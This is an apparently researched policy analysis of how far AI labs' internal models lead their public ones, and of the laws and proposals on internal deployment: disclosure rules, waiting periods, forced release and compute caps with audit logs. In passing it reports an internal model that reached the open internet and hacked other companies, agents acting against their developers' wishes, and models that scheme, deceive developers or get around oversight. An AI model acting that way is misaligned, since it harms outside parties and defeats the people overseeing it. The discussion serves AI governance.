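Averages also hide large differences between Anthropic's models. The calendar lag for Mythos Preview was 15 weeks, if Fable 5 counts as its public equivalent. dprkay finds that Model 2 and the early version of Model 3 were only 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress, and infers that each came from the same pretraining as its public counterpart. If so, a further-trained version of a public model may be only weeks ahead, while a newly pretrained model can be months ahead. The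 largest gap in a period is worth reporting alongside the average, particularly for anyone worried about misuse or theft, since a model can do harm on its first day in use.

### What a single score misses

The AECI works best for tasks with clear answers, and Lorica considers it unclear how well METR's findings apply to more complex work. Model 2's small lead on the index therefore doesn't show that it was only slightly better at a researcher's job. A company could train a model heavily on research tasks and see little change in a score that averages over many other skills.

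Tests of research ability can partly fill this gap. For Mythos 5.1, METR used one task in which the model conducted open-ended research and wrote a report, and another based on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Running the same tests on the best internal and public models, with equal computing power, would show whether the internal model's lead is larger in research than on the index.

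The index may also make progress look smoother than it is. dprkay points out that people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models, and developers train models in response to benchmarks, which could push the scores towards a straight line.

Anthropic has proposed three measures that track research more closely than benchmarks do: the share of AI R&D that AI leads, how people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate Anthropic's automation data and get a date of late 2027 for an AI that can replace human researchers. The data warrant caution because Anthropic's own models rated the work, and the tasks that AI "leads" may be easier or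 less important than the ones people keep for themselves. The share also measures how much AI is used, not how far internal models are ahead of public ones, so it could rise because staff trust the same model with more work.

### Other companies

Other developers publish much less that would help with this estimate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It is a rare comparison across companies, but it assesses the risk that agents will act against their developers' wishes, not how far the agents are ahead of public models.

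OpenAI has published figures on its researchers' use of AI, which dprkay reads as showing that daily spending by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500. That suggests use is growing rapidly, but it isn't enough to date or score an unreleased model. Google DeepMind reports steady growth on its own index, but the gap can't be calculated from that either, because the index uses a different scale from Anthropic's and a steady rate is compatible with a lead of any size. For these companies, an outsider can often establish that a stronger internal model exists, and sometimes a minimum lag, but any figure in AECI points would be a guess.

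## Choosing rules and disclosures that reach internal use

A law can require companies to disclose more about their internal models or limit what they do with those models, but legislators wrote many AI laws with product launches in mind. Whether a law applies to internal use depends on how it defines "deploy", what its research exemption covers, and which event triggers each duty.

### How to read a law

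A company can use a model internally for years without deploying it if "deploy" means giving people outside the company access, but if the word means "use", the company deploys the model on the first day its staff work with it. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed laws in the United States and the EU, and found that in most of them the word could cover more than public or commercial release. Colorado's 2024 AI law, for example, defined deploying as using a high-risk system, and some federal bills explicitly mentioned "internal use". Stix and colleagues explored possible readings without recommending them, and many of the texts were only proposals.

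A rule that defines deployment broadly can still miss internal use if its research exemption is also broad. A company may describe a model that helps build its successor as research, even though it relies on the model's work every day. Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on whether the company depends on the model, whether the model can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Regulators would still have to trust the company's account of these things. A rule that applies once a company has used a set amount of computing power to run a model would be easier to check, but it could cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

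A single law may also have several triggers, as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

Both laws define deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party, so a company must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model. The first version of New York's bill, the New York State Legislature's *A. 6453*, was broader and counted using a frontier model as deploying it.

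Other provisions of the two laws do cover internal use. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review their risk assessments before they release a model or "use it extensively internally". New York's frameworks must also cover the security of unreleased weights (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *The RAISE Act*). But neither law defines "extensively", so a company could argue that months of heavy use by a few research teams still counts as development.

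The EU AI Act uses a wider definition, applying when a developer puts an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it for the developer's own use. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think this exemption shouldn't cover work on commercial models. The Act also excludes research and testing before a system goes into service, but that exclusion would end once staff began using the system in their work.

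The Act's coverage of general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, is less clear because its duties for them begin when a developer places a model on the market. A recital, which guides how courts read the law, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would therefore reach most internal models. But the same recital exempts a developer's own model if it serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that AI R&D fits that description. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that key boundaries of the Act remain untested.

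Developers can sign a code of practice that accompanies the Act. Signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life, but they have to give regulators a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as deployment | Giving a third party access | Giving a third party access | Placing on the market or putting into service, including for own use |
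| Regular information on internal use | Confidential risk summary every quarter | Confidential risk summary every quarter | High-level safety framework |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Report even if the model is never released |
| Other ways to learn of problems | Whistleblower protections | Large developers must register | Regulators can request documents |

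Kwon and Casper identify two further gaps even when a law clearly covers internal use. First, internal models keep changing after a company has assessed them. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on company data and connecting it to new tools. The model may be far more capable by March, but if the company calls each change minor, it owes no new disclosure until the next quarterly summary. Second, regulators receive summaries without the evidence behind them, and they can't request documents about a model they don't know exists.

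The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from September 2025, has the same problem. Officials could request a developer's code and weights, but the ban on deploying without complying applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. More recent bills address internal use, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require developers to explain how they review risks before deploying a model internally, send the government confidential risk summaries, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a report when an internal model showed, unprompted, that it could materially speed up AI research. Under both bills, developers would have to inform the government about internal use but would not need its approval first.

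Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that federal law let the government block internal training and deployment, as well as releases, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland (2026) quotes the proposal in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

### What companies could disclose

Stix and colleagues make five recommendations to AI companies:

- Test models for scheming before internal use, and put controls in place.
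- Decide who may use each internal model, and under what conditions.
- Set up a board and a technical team to oversee internal deployment.
- Give selected staff and government agencies a system card before internal deployment.
- Prepare emergency plans with governments.

The system card would be the most useful of these for tracking internal models because it would create a record of a model before most staff used it, though the public would not see the card.

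IFP wants companies to publish much more information, in five categories: general AI capabilities and the science behind them; abilities relevant to AI R&D; how far each company has automated its own AI R&D; how the company manages the risks, including any incidents; and the documents that describe how its models should behave. The category on automated R&D includes the capability gap, which is the difference in test scores between a company's internal and public models. It also includes how often people review the AI's work and how the company divides its computing power, both close to measures that Anthropic has proposed.

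US law requires almost no public disclosure in the first three categories. IFP would keep disclosure in those categories voluntary and make it compulsory only for risk management, incidents and model behaviour documents. Forecasters would therefore still depend on companies to volunteer the figures they need most. Incident reporting rules also have gaps. IFP says neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the open internet and hacked other companies.

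Embedded evaluators can check a company's account without publishing its secrets. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with them and calls for a law requiring them at every frontier company. METR's assessment shows the limits of this approach, because the public version omits evidence that METR's staff saw and Anthropic later redacted. A law could bar companies from redacting a few specific facts, such as the date most staff got each model and the model's score on a common index.

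Companies object that disclosure helps their rivals, which was Anthropic's reason for the redactions. Kokotajlo thinks developers will race about as hard whether or not companies are open. If he is right, openness won't make rivals try much harder, but they may still go faster once they learn how another company's training method works.

IFP has a better answer because it treats different kinds of information differently. It argues that leading American and Chinese companies probably know most industry-wide technical metrics already, and that the public interest in knowing about each company's automation outweighs commercial sensitivity. It would let companies keep some new breakthroughs secret. By the same logic, a date or a test score should be fairly safe to publish, since it shows rivals how far behind they are but not how to catch up. Even Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project,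 thinks publishing all AI research makes more sense under an international agreement than if the United States did it alone.

### Making new models wait

A waiting period limits use directly. Amodei proposes barring a significantly more capable model from helping to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, and letting a government agency extend the wait substantially. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It starts when the company finishes training a model that "advances the frontier" and blocks research aimed at making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer over time.

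Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models. Together, the two policies let its researchers use a new model after two weeks while the public has no access to it. The AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against this combination, in which release is delayed but development and internal use are not. The gap between internal and public models grows throughout the pause unless the internal models stop improving.

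Waiting periods also need a clear starting point, which is hard to define when a company keeps training and adjusting the same model. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes starting the clock when the developer files a checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of the exact weights, so the developer can't substitute another version later. Until the wait ends, staff could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would initially be 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that emerge when many copies work together, take longer to find.

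The rule would cover a whole family of models as soon as one checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. This would partly close the gap in Kwon and Casper's example, because small changes add up when each checkpoint is compared with the same earlier model. People would still disagree about what counts as "substantially". In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

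During the wait, the developer could keep training the checkpoint. annawang considered blocking training of the next checkpoint, but thought this would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Researchers would also keep finding better algorithms while training was blocked, and could apply them all at once when it resumed, causing a sudden jump in capability. Letting training continue avoids the jump, but the developer may have a stronger checkpoint ready before the first one clears its wait.

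The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a much longer delay, with companies allowed to use a model for AI R&D only once at least nine months have passed since it finished training. The public would then probably get each model before the company could use it for that research, which the group calls a "negative internal-public gap". The group also argues that the rule should appeal to people who doubt recursive self-improvement, because the rule would slow progress very little if they are right.

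### Requiring public release first

Patel supports Amodei's waiting period but would require the company to release the model during it. Companies could not use a model to help build its successor until the public had had access to it for at least 90 days. Brinton proposes a simpler rule with no fixed wait, under which companies could use only publicly released models for internal R&D.

A forced release could put a powerful model in the hands of people who want to build weapons or attack computer systems. Patel replies that companies could take as long as they needed to add safeguards first. If the safeguards still aren't good enough for the public, he argues, the company shouldn't trust the model to build its successor, because a failure there could be far worse.

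This reply works well for a model that might deceive its developers, but less well for one that is dangerous only because outsiders could misuse it. A company could reasonably trust vetted staff with a model that would help a determined outsider make a biological weapon. Patel's rule would still stop those staff from using it for AI R&D until the company had solved the public misuse problem.

Patel would also allow public models to refuse frontier AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use them to build their own successors during the wait. Fable 5 already blocks some of this work. The drawback is that outsiders couldn't then test the model on such research, the task the rule is mainly meant to address, although they could still find out whether it lies or cheats on other tasks.

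### One model under each rule

Suppose every rule covers a model that a company finishes training on day 0. The company files the model's hash the same day and releases the model to the public on day 105, the same lag as between Mythos Preview's internal deployment and the release of Fable 5.

| Rule | Earliest day it could ever help build its successor | Earliest day if released on day 105 | Has the public seen it by then? |
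|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary wait | 14 | 14 | No |
| annawang's wait, at first | 10 | 10 | No |
| annawang's wait, at its longest | 90 | 90 | No |
| Amodei's proposal | 60 to 90 | 60 to 90 | No |
| AI Futures Project's nine months | About 274 | About 274 | Yes, for about 24 weeks |
| Patel's rule | 90 | 195 | Yes, for 90 days |
| Brinton's rule | 0 | 105 | Yes, from that day |

The earliest possible days for Patel's and Brinton's rules assume that the company releases the model on day 0. Brinton's rule would then impose no delay, and it would give companies a reason to rush their safety testing. If a company paused all releases, as Anthropic has, both rules would keep the new model out of AI R&D until the pause ended.

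### Whether a wait buys enough time

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, welcomes Amodei's proposal but thinks it does not go far enough. He estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait for every improvement in a model, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI R&D by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic's 14-day version applied throughout the same period, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

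Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are limited because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates are not independent, since both come from the same group's modelling. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but by these estimates his own proposal would add only about a third of a year.

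Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in such a close race. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continued, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The deeper disagreement is about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei thinks companies can make the risks very small with the right choices, and that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower progress, and that the United States can't slow down for that long without an agreement with China. He would pause AI R&D as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement.

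Another option is to cap the share of computing power that a company uses to make its models more capable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate a cap about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. They would ideally use both, since the cap slows progress immediately and the waiting period has more lasting benefits.

Each of these limits needs a way to catch cheating. A hash can prove which weights a developer filed, but not that nobody used them during the wait. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every computing job, including which model ran and which research jobs it launched. A third-party auditor would check the company's published totals against the logs. Dean and Larsen designed this for compute caps but say it could also verify waiting periods. They admit that their basic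 method would not stop a company determined to cheat, and estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. For a waiting period, auditors would also have to decide which jobs count as AI R&D, and a company could try to disguise research as safety testing.

An American rule would not bind foreign developers, but Brinton thinks the United States would keep its lead over China under the rule he proposes. In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that the lead was about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. The group adds that racing ahead may not protect the lead, since American companies cannot yet stop a foreign government from stealing their models. If China looked close to overtaking the United States, the group would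 want the United States to speed up again.
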